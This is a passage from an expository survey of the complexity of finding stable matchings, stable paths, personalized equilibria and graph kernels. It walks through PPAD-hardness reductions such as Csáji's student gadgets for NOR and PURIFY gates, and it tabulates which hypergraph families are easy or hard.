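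In the ring's solution, every node puts weight 1/2 on each of its two paths. Each node's weights sum to 1, which satisfies the unity condition. The tree condition also holds, because A puts 1/2 on its path through B and B puts 1/2 on B→d. The solution is stable because A cannot put more weight on A→B→d without exceeding B's weight on B→d, and A would not gain by putting more on A→d, since its whole unit is already on paths at least as good. The same reasoning applies to B and C.

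This is the only stable solution, because the weights on the three direct paths must satisfy the same equations as the players' values in the three-player preference game of the previous section.

Haxell and Wilfong proved that every input has a fractional stable solution. According to Kintali, their proof has two stages. For any ε > 0, they first use Scarf's lemma to find a solution in which a node may exceed the limit on any segment by up to ε. They then let ε shrink to 0. Since all the weights lie between 0 and 1, some sequence of these approximate solutions converges to an exact solution. The second stage shows that an exact solution exists but not how to find it, so the proof left the difficulty of the exact problem open.

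They also showed that the weights need not be multiples of 1/2. For matching in pairs, however, a theorem of Jimmy Tan guarantees a stable solution in which every weight is 0, 1/2 or 1, as Aharoni and Fleiner explain.

### Why finding stable paths is PPAD-hard

The reduction from preference games to stable paths is much shorter than the reduction to stable matching. Each player i becomes a node with a direct path to d. For every player j that i prefers to itself, i also has a path through j and then to d. Node i ranks its paths in the order of player i's list, with the direct path last.

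The weight on i's direct path represents the weight that player i puts on itself. Under the tree condition, i can put no more weight on the path through j than j puts on its own direct path, which is the rule of a preference game. The direct path has no shorter segment that could be full, so stability requires i to use its whole unit. For the other paths, it requires i to fill its favourites first. The stable solutions are therefore the equilibria of the game.

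The hard inputs use arbitrary preferences, but nodes in real networks often prefer shorter paths. Kintali and colleagues show that the problem stays PPAD-hard when every node ranks all paths by length, if each node may assign its own lengths to the links. In the ring, A could assign length 1 to A→B and to B→d, length 3 to A→d and length 4 to every other link. The path through B then has length 2, so A prefers it to the direct path, and every other path is longer than both.

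These lengths violate the triangle inequality, since the direct link from A to d is longer than the detour through B. If every node's lengths obeyed the inequality and every link were available, each node's direct path would be among its shortest, and it would be stable for all nodes to use their direct paths. The problem is still hard if some links are unavailable, even when all the lengths obey the inequality. If the nodes agreed on the lengths, they could all follow their shortest paths, so the difficulty comes from the differences between their preferences.

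### Personalized equilibria

Kintali and colleagues prove that finding exact stable paths is also in PPAD by reducing the problem to finding a personalized equilibrium, another of their concepts. They illustrate it with a business that sells outfits of trousers and a shirt. One manager decides what fractions of the trousers are striped and plain, and another decides what fractions of the shirts are cotton and wool. Each manager then receives half of all the clothes and matches them into outfits to sell at a separate location.

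Suppose customers at the trouser manager's location want striped trousers with cotton shirts and plain trousers with wool shirts, while those at the other location want the opposite combinations. If each manager makes equal amounts of both types, both can match everything the way their own customers want. In a Nash equilibrium of the corresponding two-player game, the managers choose types independently at random, and each gets a desired combination only half the time.

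In general, each player assigns a weight to each of its strategies. It then matches its strategies with those of the other players in the way that gives it the highest payoff, using each strategy no more than the weight its owner puts on it. In a personalized equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its weights and matching.

With two players, a fast method uses a graph with a node for each strategy of either player and an arrow to each strategy from each of the other player's best replies to it. Every strategy has a best reply, so every node has an incoming arrow, and following arrows backwards eventually leads around a loop. Each player puts equal weight on its strategies in the loop and matches each of the opponent's strategies with a best reply, so neither can do better. In the clothing example, the loop contains all four strategies.

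Finding a personalized equilibrium is PPAD-hard in games with four players. Kintali and colleagues start from a game with many small players, each of whose payoffs depend on only a few others. They colour the small players with three colours so that any two who affect each other, or who affect the same third player, have different colours, adding copies of players where necessary. For each colour, one large player then takes over the strategies of all the small players of that colour. A fourth player's payoffs force each large player to divide its weight equally among the small players it replaces.

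Kintali and colleagues left the three-player case open in 2009, and no later work appears to have settled it. *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (2023) uses a general method based on convex optimisation to give a new proof that finding a personalized equilibrium is in PPAD. Membership in PPAD limits how hard the three-player case can be but does not show whether it is hard.

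*Preference Games and Personalized Equilibria, with Applications to Fractional BGP* (2008) proved hardness but left membership open. Methods developed for Nash equilibria can find an approximate equilibrium, but the problem requires an exact one. The 2009 proof establishes membership by describing when a player could gain. Suppose a player could raise its payoff by moving weight away from every combination of strategies in some set F. Then at least one combination in F must have weight 0 in an equilibrium, because otherwise the player would make the move.

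If we knew which combinations had weight 0, a linear program could find the other weights. We can learn this from an approximate equilibrium if its error is small enough. We set the tiny weights to 0, and the linear program then finds an exact equilibrium.

Stable paths fit into this framework because each node can be treated as a player whose strategies are its paths. To put weight on A→B→d, A must match it with B's strategy B→d, which A can use only as much as B plays it, as the tree condition requires.

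The fractional Bounded Budget Connection game, a network-formation game, can encode preference games in a similar way. Each node has a budget for building links and may build a fraction of a link. It tries to send one unit of flow to a destination at minimum cost, using its own links and other nodes' links. To encode a preference game, Kintali and colleagues give each node a budget of 1 and make every link cost 1. If node j builds only a fraction of its link to the destination, that fraction limits how much flow node i can send through j, just as j's weight on itself limits i's weight on j in the preference game.

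### Kernels in directed graphs

A kernel of a directed graph is a set of nodes with no arrows between them, such that every node outside the set has an arrow from some node inside it. Aharoni and Fleiner point out that a stable matching is a kernel. The graph has a node for each pair that could form. When two pairs share a player, an arrow points from that player's preferred pair to the other pair. A kernel then consists of pairs with no players in common, and every other pair has a member who prefers their partner in the kernel.

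For example, suppose five players sit in a ring, only neighbours can pair, and everyone prefers the next player to the previous one. The five possible pairs are the nodes of a loop of five arrows. A kernel would have to contain every other node around the loop, which is impossible when the number of nodes is odd.

The fractional version gives each node a non-negative weight. A clique is a set of nodes in which every two are joined by an arrow, and the weights in any clique must sum to at most 1. In a strong fractional kernel, every node v must also have a clique of total weight 1 whose members are each either v itself or a node with an arrow to v. In the loop of five, every clique has at most two nodes, so a weight of 1/2 on each node satisfies both conditions.

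The loop of three has no fractional kernel. Its three nodes form one clique, so their weights can sum to at most 1. But each node and its predecessor must have total weight at least 1, and adding these three inequalities shows that the weights sum to at least 3/2. The triangle of pairs from earlier sections produces this loop but still has a fractional stable matching, because a fractional matching limits the weight only at each player, and no player belongs to all three pairs.

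Ron Aharoni and Ron Holzman proved that a strong fractional kernel exists if no clique contains a loop of one-way arrows. Their proof applies Scarf's lemma to matrices with a row for each maximal clique (one that cannot be enlarged). Since a graph may have exponentially many maximal cliques, Kintali and colleagues limit the size of cliques when they define the computational problem.

Another short reduction from preference games shows that this problem is PPAD-hard. For each player i and each player j on i's list, including i itself, the graph has a node (i, j) whose weight represents i's weight on j. Arrows run from each player's more preferred options to the less preferred ones. An extra node between (j, j) and (i, j) has weight 1 minus that of (j, j), which prevents i from putting more weight on j than j puts on itself.

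Kintali and colleagues add more nodes to remove one-way loops from the cliques. This appears unnecessary when the lists are strict, because each player's options are already in a single order from best to worst. Kintali had proved in 2008 that the problem is hard even if no clique has more than three nodes.

### How the problems reduce to one another

In the chains below, each problem reduces to the next:

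- preference game → fractional stable matching → core point → Scarf's lemma → END OF THE LINE
- preference game → strong fractional kernel → Scarf's lemma → END OF THE LINE
- preference game → fractional stable paths → personalized equilibrium → END OF THE LINE
- preference game → fractional network formation → personalized equilibrium → END OF THE LINE

END OF THE LINE reduces back to preference games through the cube problem from the previous section, so each of the four chains of reductions forms a loop. The problems are therefore equally hard up to a polynomial factor. Some reductions also connect different chains, such as Haxell and Wilfong's direct reduction from fractional stable matching to fractional stable paths.

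### Hard games with few options per player

Many applications limit how many coalitions a player can consider. In *On the Complexity of Stable Fractional Hypergraph Matching*, Ishizuka and Kamiyama (2018) proved that fractional stable matching is PPAD-complete when each player belongs to at most three coalitions, but solvable in polynomial time when each belongs to at most two.

They state that the proof by Kintali and colleagues already implied hardness with five coalitions per player, although the count in the previous section allows six. The difference does not affect their result, because their reduction works from any number of coalitions per player.

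If a player v ranks k coalitions, the reduction replaces v with k copies, v1 to vk. Copy v1 joins v's favourite coalition, v2 joins the second favourite, and so on. The reduction also adds a new player, called a connector here, between each two successive copies. The connector can pair with either copy and prefers the earlier one. Each copy prefers to pair with the connector before it, then to join its original coalition, then to pair with the connector after it.

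Suppose that v's four coalitions have weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, from best to worst. The copies then have these weights:

| Copy | Pair with connector before | Original coalition | Pair with connector after |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | – | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| v2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| v3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| v4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |

Stability forces these values. The first connector likes its pair with v1 best, so that pair gets all of the 0.8 that v1 has left. This leaves the connector with 0.2 for v2. The connectors thus pass along a running total of the weight on v's better coalitions. For v3 that total is 0.5, and adding the 0.4 on its original coalition gives 0.9. Because this is less than 1, v3 is not the contented member of that coalition, just as v would not have been in the original game. Each copy belongs to at most three coalitions and each connector to two.

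When every player belongs to at most two coalitions, a simple procedure finds the weights. If all the members of a coalition like it best, the procedure gives it weight 1 and gives weight 0 to every coalition that shares a member with it. It then sets these coalitions aside and repeats the step with the rest. When no remaining coalition is the favorite of all its members, every remaining coalition gets weight 1/2. Each of these has a member who prefers another remaining coalition, and the weights of that member's two coalitions sum to 1. In an example from Ishizuka and Kamiyama with seven coalitions, one gets weight 1, two get 0 and four get 1/2. The triangle has no coalition that both its members like best, so all three pairs get 1/2 at once.

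When each coalition has one utility vector, core points of these games are therefore easy to find as well.

Csáji (2022), in *On the complexity of stable hypergraph matching, stable multicommodity flow*, proved that fractional stable matching is PPAD-complete even if every coalition has at most three members and every player belongs to at most three coalitions. He also presented this result at a seminar listed by the Rényi Institute (2022). His 2026 proof establishes the same two bounds by reducing from Pure-Circuit instead.

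In 2022, Csáji proved that finding a stable fractional solution is PPAD-complete for two matching problems, and derived the result about small coalitions from them. One is the assignment of doctors to hospitals when some doctors form couples. The other is three-dimensional matching, in which the players fall into three groups and each coalition takes one member from each. Limiting the number of coalitions per player need not make coalitions larger, because the copies and connectors of Ishizuka and Kamiyama add only pairs and leave the original coalitions the same size.

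Lowering either bound to two makes the problem solvable in polynomial time, so it is then not PPAD-hard unless PPAD is in FP. If all coalitions are pairs, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the half-integral solutions in Tan's theorem.

*On the complexity of stable hypergraph matching, stable multicommodity flow* also covers markets in which several goods move through a network of traders. Each trader ranks its trading partners separately for each good, and each pair of partners ranks the goods they could trade. A flow is stable if no chain of traders would all gain from moving more of some good along the chain, including by displacing a lower-ranked good on a full link. Csáji uses Scarf's lemma to give a simpler proof that a stable flow always exists. Finding one is PPAD-complete, even with constant bounds on the number of goods and the number of links per trader.

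## When whole-number solutions exist but may still be hard to find

Fractional solutions let coalitions form part-time, which many coalitions cannot do. *Stable Hypergraph Matching in Unimodular Hypergraphs* (Biró, Csáji and Schlotter, 2025) gives two examples: a group of parties either forms a government or does not, and a contract to renovate a road needs every town involved to sign. These cases need an integral solution, in which every coalition has weight 0 or 1 and each player belongs to at most one coalition that forms. Such a solution is a stable matching if every coalition that does not form has a member who belongs to a formed coalition they prefer.

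The triangle of pairs has a fractional stable matching but no integral one. Deciding whether a given instance has an integral stable matching is NP-complete, even when the players fall into three groups and every coalition has one member from each. Csáji credits this result to Cheng Ng and Daniel Hirschberg (1991). Some instances have no integral stable matching, so the argument that makes NP-hardness unlikely for core points does not apply here.

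For some families of coalitions, however, a stable matching exists whatever the players prefer. Two 2026 preprints show for which of these families a fast algorithm can find one.

### When Scarf's lemma gives whole numbers

The fractional matchings of a hypergraph form a polytope with one coordinate for each coalition. A corner is a point of the polytope that is not a mixture of two others. Scarf's lemma always produces a corner, because the columns of a feasible basis are linearly independent. If all the corners have whole-number coordinates, the lemma produces an ordinary stable matching.

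In the triangle, the weights of the three pairs satisfy a system of three equations, one for each player, with determinant 2. By Cramer's rule, each weight is a whole number divided by the determinant, in this case 1/2. A hypergraph's incidence matrix has a 1 where a player belongs to a coalition and a 0 elsewhere. If every square submatrix has determinant 0, 1 or −1, the matrix is called totally unimodular, and the division never produces a fraction.

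Integral corners also make time-sharing unnecessary for balance. The weights of any balanced collection are then a mixture of partitions of the players, each using only coalitions from the collection. So if every coalition in the collection can attain its part of a utility vector, the players can attain the whole vector by forming the groups in any one of these partitions. A game in which coalitions either form or do not is therefore balanced, and any stable matching gives a core point.

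### Families with integral corners

László Lovász showed in 1972 that the matching polytope has only integral corners exactly when the hypergraph is normal. A hypergraph is normal if, for every selection of its hyperedges, the smallest number of colours needed to give overlapping hyperedges different colours equals the largest number of selected hyperedges that contain any one player. The triangle is not normal, because each player belongs to only two pairs, but any two of the three pairs overlap, so they need three colours.

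Several narrower families are easier to picture:

- A unimodular hypergraph has a totally unimodular incidence matrix. Pairs of one worker and one firm are the standard example.
- In a network hypergraph, the players are the links of a tree, each link has a direction, and every hyperedge is a directed path. A two-sided market fits on a star. The workers' links point towards the centre and the firms' links point away from it, so a path of two links is one worker with one firm.
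- In a subtree hypergraph, the players are the points of a tree and every hyperedge is a connected part of it. Towns on a road network without loops are an example, if only connected groups of towns sign contracts.
- In a subpath hypergraph, the players stand in a row and every hyperedge is an unbroken stretch, as when parties on a left–right scale form coalitions without gaps.
- In a laminar hypergraph, any two hyperedges are either disjoint or nested, like the teams, departments and divisions of a firm.

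Every laminar hypergraph is a subpath hypergraph, and every subpath hypergraph is both a network hypergraph and a subtree hypergraph. Network hypergraphs are unimodular, and unimodular hypergraphs are normal.

Subtree hypergraphs are normal but need not be unimodular. Let D be the centre of a star with leaves A, B and C, and let the coalitions be ABD, BCD and CAD. The rows for A, B and C form the incidence matrix of a triangle, whose determinant is ±2, which rules out unimodularity. But all three coalitions contain D, so their nonnegative weights sum to at most 1. This constraint implies those for A, B and C, so every corner of the feasible region is integral.

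### An algorithm for subtree hypergraphs

Biró and colleagues find stable matchings in subtree hypergraphs with a short recursive algorithm. Any point of the tree can serve as the root, and a coalition's top is its member nearest the root. The algorithm picks a coalition f whose top, t, is as far from the root as possible. It sets f aside, deletes every coalition that t likes less than f, and solves the remaining problem in the same way. If t is unmatched in the result, the algorithm adds f to the matching.

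Any coalition that overlaps f must contain t, since otherwise its top would be further from the root than t. So if t is free, f does not conflict with anything in the matching. If t is not free, it is in a coalition it prefers to f, because the algorithm has deleted the worse ones. In both cases, t has no reason to help form any of the coalitions the algorithm left out at this step.

Suppose the parties A, B, C and D stand in a row, with A as the root, and the possible coalitions are AB, BC, CD and BCD. B prefers BC to AB. C likes BC best, then CD, then BCD. The algorithm starts with CD, whose top is C, and deletes BCD. It then takes BC, whose top is B, and deletes AB. No coalitions remain, so B is free and BC forms. C is no longer free, so CD does not form, and A and D stay alone.

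### Network hypergraphs: from coalitions to kernels and back

Network hypergraphs include two-sided markets, which subtree hypergraphs cannot represent in general. In August 2026, Chandrasekaran and Kalathur gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for finding stable matchings in all network hypergraphs (*Polynomial-time Stable Matching in Network Hypergraphs*).

The algorithm first builds a conflict digraph with a node for every coalition, including each player alone. As in the previous section's digraph of pairs, if two coalitions share a player, an arrow runs from the one that player prefers to the one they like less, and the stable matchings are exactly the kernels. If the shared players disagree about which coalition is better, arrows run both ways.

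Deciding whether a digraph has a kernel is NP-complete in general, so this translation is not enough by itself. The tree provides the missing structure, because if every two directed paths in a collection share a link, then all of them have a common link. A clique in the conflict digraph is a set of coalitions that overlap pairwise, so they have a player in common. The coalition that this player likes best has an arrow to all the others in the clique. A digraph in which every clique has such a node is called clique-acyclic.

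The directions of the links matter here. Three undirected links that meet at a centre form three paths of two links each. Every two of these paths share a link, but no link belongs to all three, which reproduces the triangle. If the links are directed, two of them must both point towards the centre or both point away from it, and no directed path can use both of those links.

The next step is to find a kernel using a method from *Perfect graphs with polynomially computable kernels* (Pass-Lanneau, Igarashi and Meunier, 2018). The method repeatedly splits the graph at a clique whose removal would disconnect it, until no such clique remains. In this family, each remaining piece is the conflict digraph of a two-sided market, where Gale and Shapley's algorithm finds a kernel.

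The kernels of two pieces may differ on the clique that both pieces contain. Pass-Lanneau and colleagues therefore solve one piece repeatedly, each time setting aside any clique node in its kernel, until a kernel contains no clique node. They then solve the rest of the graph together with the nodes they set aside. If the resulting kernel contains one of these nodes, they join that kernel to the earlier one that contained the same node. Otherwise, they join it to the kernel without clique nodes. For a clique of k nodes, they solve the first piece at most k + 1 times, so the total time stays polynomial.

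Finally, the algorithm translates the kernel back. Its nodes are the coalitions that form.

Chandrasekaran and Kalathur report that ChatGPT-5.6 Sol Max found the connection behind the algorithm and that they verified it. Earlier papers already contained the ingredients. *On the complexity of stable hypergraph matching, stable multicommodity flow* used the same translation for subtree hypergraphs. *Directed paths on a tree* (2009) gave a fast algorithm for finding kernels for such paths, but only for digraphs without arrows in both directions.

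### Players who can join several coalitions

The translation to kernels works only if each player joins at most one coalition, because a kernel cannot contain two nodes with an arrow between them. In many applications, players have a capacity greater than one, such as a university that admits many students. With capacities, a coalition that does not form must have a member who has filled every place with coalitions they prefer to it.

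Total unimodularity keeps the corners integral for any whole-number capacities, so unimodular hypergraphs always have a stable solution. A normal hypergraph may have none when some capacities are greater than one. For example, suppose that D has three places in the star with coalitions ABD, BCD and CAD. D has room for all three coalitions and no reason to refuse any of them, so the problem reduces to the triangle on A, B and C, which has no stable solution if their preferences form a cycle.

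Any hypergraph becomes a subtree hypergraph if we add one player, with enough places, to every coalition. Biró and colleagues prove that deciding whether a stable solution exists is NP-hard for subtree hypergraphs with capacities. The problem remains NP-hard even if the tree is a star, only one player has more than one place, and no coalition has more than four members. For laminar hypergraphs, they find a solution in polynomial time for any capacities.

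They also study University Dual Admission, a problem from Hungarian higher education. A student applies to a programme that a university runs with a company. Both the university and the programme must accept the student, both have limited places, and they may rank students differently. The coalitions are triples of a student, a university and one of its programmes. Each triple is a directed path of three links in a tree, so the triples form a network hypergraph and a stable assignment always exists.

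If every university has one place, a version of Gale and Shapley's algorithm finds a stable assignment in linear time. With more places, the algorithm can run forever. In an example from Biró and colleagues, university U has two places and runs programmes p, q and r, while university V has one place and runs programme s. Each programme has one place.

| Student | Choices, in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | p |
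| 2 | q |
| 3 | p, then s |
| 4 | s, then r |

U prefers 4 to 3, 3 to 2 and 2 to 1. Programme p prefers 1 to 3, and both s and V prefer 3 to 4.

Student 3 applies to p and student 4 to s. Then student 1 applies to p, which rejects 3, and student 2 takes q, which fills U. Student 3 moves to s and displaces 4, who applies to r. U is full, so it drops 1 to admit 4. Programme p is now empty, and 3 would prefer it to s. If the students start applying again from this point, they repeat the same steps and end in the same place. The procedure fails because p has to choose between 1 and 3 before it is clear whether U will fill up. A stable assignment does exist, in which 2, 3 and 4 get their first choices and 1 gets nothing.

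### Pure-Circuit

Csáji proved that University Dual Admission is PPAD-complete. His reduction starts from Pure-Circuit, which Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022), in *Pure-Circuit*, introduced and proved PPAD-complete. The input is a circuit that may contain loops. The task is to give each node the value 0, 1 or undefined so that every gate obeys its rule:

- A NOR gate has two inputs and one output. If both inputs are 0, the output is 1. If at least one input is 1, the output is 0. Otherwise the output can be anything.
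- A PURIFY gate has one input and two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs equal it. If the input is undefined, at least one output must still be 0 or 1.

Consider a loop in which a PURIFY gate turns a into b and c, and a NOR gate turns b and c back into a. If a is 0, then b and c are both 0, which forces a to be 1, a contradiction. If a is 1, then b and c are both 1, which forces a to be 0, also a contradiction. So a must be undefined. Neither b nor c can be 1, since that would make a equal to 0, and they cannot both be 0, since that would make a equal to 1. In every solution, one of them is 0 and the other is undefined.

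Without PURIFY gates, setting every node to undefined would solve any circuit. Deligkas and colleagues also show that the problem becomes easy if an input of 1 no longer determines a gate's output when the other input is undefined.

The undefined value serves the same role as the fractions that the LESS gadget produced in the original hardness proof. A tree of PURIFY gates replaces that proof's many sample points. It produces many copies of a value, most of which are valid.

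### A NOR gate made of students

Csáji represents each node of the circuit by three students. Each student's first choice is a home programme in the gadget for the gate that computes the node, and the second choice is an input programme in the gadget for the gate that uses the node. The node's value is 0 if all three students are at home, 1 if all three are away, and undefined otherwise. Students away from home always get their input programmes, so a gadget only has to count arrivals. An input sends no students if its value is 0 and three if its value is 1.

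The NOR gadget has two universities, and each of its programmes has one place:

- The main university has nine places. It runs six input programmes, one for each student who might arrive, and seven further programmes, d1 to d7.
- The output university has three places. It runs the home programmes of the three output students and three further programmes, f1 to f3.
- Seven dummy students, D1 to D7, each apply only to the programme d with the same number.
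- Three reserve students, T1 to T3, each prefer the programme d with their number to the programme f with their number. The programmes d1 to d3 prefer the dummy to the reserve.

The main university ranks arrivals first, then reserves, then dummies from D7 down to D1. The output university ranks the reserves above the output students.

Suppose at most one student arrives. The main university then has at most 1 + 7 = 8 students, so it always has a free place. Every dummy gets its programme, since the programme prefers the dummy and the university has room. The three reserves must go to f1, f2 and f3, and they fill the output university. All three output students are away, and the output is 1.

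Suppose that at least three students arrive. If any reserve is missing from the main university, let Tk be the lowest-numbered missing reserve. At most eight students (six arrivals and two reserves) rank above Tk there, so the university would accept Tk. Programme dk must therefore be refusing Tk, which means that Dk holds it. The university ranks the higher-numbered dummies above Dk, so they must all have places too. The university then has at least three arrivals, k − 1 reserves and 8 − k dummies, which is at least ten students for nine places. This is impossible, so all three reserves are at the main university. The output university has room for all its output students, and the output is 0.

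With exactly two arrivals, any number of the three output students can be away. This case occurs only when an input is undefined and neither input is 1, and a NOR gate then allows any output.

### A PURIFY gate made of students

The PURIFY gadget has a single university with seven places. It runs three input programmes and the home programmes of six output students, three for the output v and three for the output w. It ranks arrivals first, then four reserves, then the students of w, then those of v. Two reserves wait for home programmes of v and two for home programmes of w. When the university turns away an output student whose programme has a reserve, the reserve takes the programme, so the number of students does not fall. The output students therefore leave in groups:

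| Arrivals | Students of v away | Students of w away | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | v = 0, w = 0 |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 | w = 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 to 2 | v = 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | v = 1, w = 1 |

At least one output is always 0 or 1, as the rule requires.

These counts also solve the loop of a, b and c, with b as v and c as w. If none of a's students were away, none of b's or c's would be either, and the NOR gadget would send all of a's students away, a contradiction. If two or three of a's students were away, all three of b's would be too, and the NOR gadget would keep a's students at home, again a contradiction. So exactly one of a's students is away. All of c's students are then at home, and exactly two of b's must be away, because fewer than two arrivals at the NOR gadget would send all of a's students away. So c has the value 0, and a and b are undefined.

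University Dual Admission is therefore PPAD-complete even if no university has more than nine places, every programme has one place and no student applies to more than two programmes. Finding a stable solution in a network hypergraph is also PPAD-complete once capacities reach nine, even with coalitions of three. Csáji derives the same result for markets in which couples apply to pairs of hospitals and every hospital on one side is tied to a fixed hospital on the other. These markets always have a stable assignment, which markets with couples may not have in general. Changing the hospitals' capacities slightly does not make a stable assignment easy to find.

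### Hardness with one place per player

If each player can join only one coalition, a gadget cannot count arrivals against a large capacity. Csáji instead represents each node by two students who carry opposite signals. The node's value is 1 if only the first student is away, 0 if only the second is away, and undefined if both are at home or both are away.

A NOR gate then splits into an AND and an OR. For the AND, the output's first student must be away exactly when the second students of both inputs are away. For the OR, the output's second student must be away exactly when the first student of at least one input is away. The OR gadget uses two helpers, one for each student who might arrive. Each helper can pair with its arrival, or both helpers can join the output student in a coalition of three, which is the output student's home. The helpers prefer the arrivals, so if either student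 arrives, a helper leaves and the output student cannot be at home. Otherwise, the coalition of three forms.

The PURIFY gate has to turn two identical signals into a definite value. Its main component is a pair of small marriage markets, each with two men and two women. The men's and women's preferences conflict, so each market has two stable matchings, one that the men prefer and one that the women prefer. A man from one market can also pair with a man from the other, and both would rather do so than accept their partners in the women's matchings. So when neither input student arrives, the men's matching forms in at least one market, which keeps that market's output student away from home. A second copy, with the signals reversed, handles the case in which both input students arrive.

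It remains to show that the hypergraph is unimodular. If no coalition has more than three members and no player belongs to more than three coalitions, this can be checked on a graph that links each player to their coalitions. It is enough that every loop without a shortcut has a length divisible by four. The triangle's loop, A–AB–B–BC–C–CA–A, has length six and fails, while the loop in each marriage market has length eight and passes. Csáji designed the gadgets so that loops through several of them also pass, so he only had to check each type of gadget once.

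Finding a stable matching is PPAD-complete for unimodular hypergraphs, even if no coalition has more than three members, no player belongs to more than three coalitions, and no two coalitions share more than one player. The same holds for normal hypergraphs. Without the stability requirement, a linear program can find the largest matching in any unimodular hypergraph, so the difficulty comes entirely from the preferences.

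Csáji says that he used Claude and ChatGPT to explore proof strategies and develop gadgets, and that he checked all the proofs himself. His paper and the one by Chandrasekaran and Kalathur are recent preprints, but both proofs are short enough for other specialists to check quickly.

### Kernels in perfect graphs

Csáji's theorem also answers an older question in graph theory. A graph is perfect if, in the graph itself and in every graph left after removing nodes, the smallest number of colours needed to give neighbours different colours equals the size of the largest clique. Endre Boros and Vladimir Gurvich proved in 1996 that every perfect graph with clique-acyclic arrows has a kernel. *Revisiting classical results on kernels in digraphs* (2025) adds that only perfect graphs have this guarantee. The loop of five arrows from the previous section has no kernel, and it is not perfect because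 it needs three colours but its largest clique has two nodes.

The proofs of the theorem gave no fast way to compute a kernel. Pass-Lanneau and colleagues found polynomial-time algorithms for some types of perfect graph, including chordal graphs, in which every loop of four or more nodes has a shortcut. They left the general case open.

In Csáji's hypergraphs, two overlapping coalitions share exactly one player, so the conflict digraph has a single arrow between them. This digraph is clique-acyclic, its underlying graph is perfect, and its kernels are the stable matchings. Finding a kernel in a clique-acyclic orientation of a perfect graph is therefore PPAD-hard, even if no clique has more than three nodes. The problem is PPAD-complete if the input lists all the maximal cliques. Without the list, membership in PPAD is unproven, because the matrices in Scarf's lemma may be exponentially larger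 than the graph.

### Choosing the best stable matching

Biró and colleagues prove that finding the best stable matching, measured by a weight on each coalition, is NP-hard even for laminar hypergraphs, where finding any one stable matching is easy. The problem stays NP-hard when one coalition has weight 1 and all the others have weight 0, which amounts to deciding whether a stable matching can include that coalition.

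The proof encodes a logical formula made of clauses that must all be true. Each variable becomes a pair of players who can team up under either of two contracts, "true" and "false". Each clause becomes a coalition of all the players. An extra player, z, can join one of these large coalitions or stay alone, and likes being alone least. Preferences are set so that someone in a variable's pair refuses a clause's coalition exactly when the pair's contract makes the clause true. If z is alone in a stable matching, every large coalition must have at least one player who refuses it, so the contracts make every clause true. Conversely, any assignment that satisfies the formula gives a stable matching in which z is alone.

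This does not conflict with the evidence that TFNP problems are not NP-hard, because we know of no quick way to check that a stable matching has maximum weight.

In University Dual Admission, assigning as many students as possible is NP-hard even if every university and programme has only one place. In two-sided markets, however, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a maximum-weight stable matching.

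### Where the boundary lies

The table shows how hard it is to find any stable solution in each family, except in the first row, where the task is to decide whether one exists.

| Family | Always exists with one place each? | One place per player | Several places per player | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hypergraphs | No | NP-complete | NP-hard | Ng and Hirschberg |
| Laminar | Yes | Polynomial | Polynomial | Biró and colleagues |
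| Subpath | Yes | Polynomial | Exists, complexity open | Biró and colleagues |
| Subtree | Yes | Polynomial | May not exist, NP-hard to decide | Biró and colleagues |
| Network | Yes | Polynomial | PPAD-complete | Chandrasekaran and Kalathur; Csáji |
| Unimodular | Yes | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete | Csáji |
| Normal | Yes | PPAD-complete | May not exist, NP-hard to decide | Csáji; Biró and colleagues |

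With one place per player, the boundary between easy and hard lies somewhere between network and unimodular hypergraphs. Paul Seymour proved that all totally unimodular matrices can be built from network matrices, their transposes and one exceptional matrix. Transposing a network matrix swaps the roles of players and coalitions, so each player is a directed path in a tree, and each coalition consists of all the players whose paths use a particular link, like the commuters on one stretch of road. Csáji leaves open whether stable matchings are easy to find in these hypergraphs.

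The subpath case with capacities is open. Dual admission is easy with a university capacity of one and hard with a capacity of nine, but nobody has settled the capacities in between. For kernels, the main open case that Csáji lists is perfect graphs that are claw-free, meaning that no node has three neighbours that are all unconnected to one another. Pass-Lanneau and colleagues solved this case when every arrow runs one way, but not when some run both ways, as they do when two coalitions share players who disagree.

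## Relaxations of stability that remain hard

The hardness results so far concern exact solutions to the problem as given, but many applications could accept an approximate solution or a small change to the problem. A freelancer may not mind if the division of her working week is off by 1%, a hospital may be able to add a post, and a kidney exchange may have a few spare donors. Allowing either small errors in the weights or small changes in capacities still leaves the problem PPAD-hard in general. Extra resources can restore stability where the core is empty, but the known proof of this still starts from Scarf's lemma.

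### Small errors in the weights

Kintali and colleagues define an approximate equilibrium for preference games, the games in which players spread weight over one another. For an error e, the weights form an e-equilibrium if every player i meets three conditions:

- The weights that i puts on the players on its list, including itself, sum to 1.
- For every player j, i's weight on j is at most e more than j's weight on itself.
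- For every player j on i's list, either i has put at least 1 − e on j and the players it likes better, or i's weight on j is within e of j's weight on itself.

With e = 0, this is the exact definition. In the cycle of three players with the lists (B, A), (C, B) and (A, C), the only exact equilibrium gives each player the value 1/2. With e = 0.01, the values 0.515, 0.495 and 0.495 for A, B and C also qualify. For example, A puts 0.485 on B, which is 0.01 less than B's value.

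Finding an e-equilibrium is PPAD-hard when e is inverse-polynomial, meaning that it shrinks like 1 divided by a fixed power of the number of players. The cube from the exact proof is divided too finely to prove this. If it has 2^100 cubelets along each side, an error of one in a million in a coordinate spans about 10^24 of them.

Kintali and colleagues instead use a fixed-point problem that Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng developed for two-player Nash equilibria. Its grid has n dimensions but only eight cells along each side, so a rough value is enough to locate a point along each axis, although the 8^n cells are still too many to search. A circuit gives each grid point one of n + 1 colours, and a solution is a small simplex (the n-dimensional version of a triangle) whose corners have all the colours. The game averages the circuit's output over n³ sample points, and an inverse-polynomial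 error is small enough for the average to be reliable.

Errors can also grow inside the game. If the inputs of a logic gadget are within d of 0 or 1, its output is within 2d + 6e of the correct value. The error roughly doubles at each gate, so an error of 0.001 could reach 1 after ten successive gates. To prevent this, the proof places a LESS gadget after every gate to compare the output with 1/2. LESS is unreliable only when its inputs are close together, and an output near 0 or 1 is far from 1/2. LESS therefore returns a value within d of the correct one, so errors don't accumulate from gate to gate.

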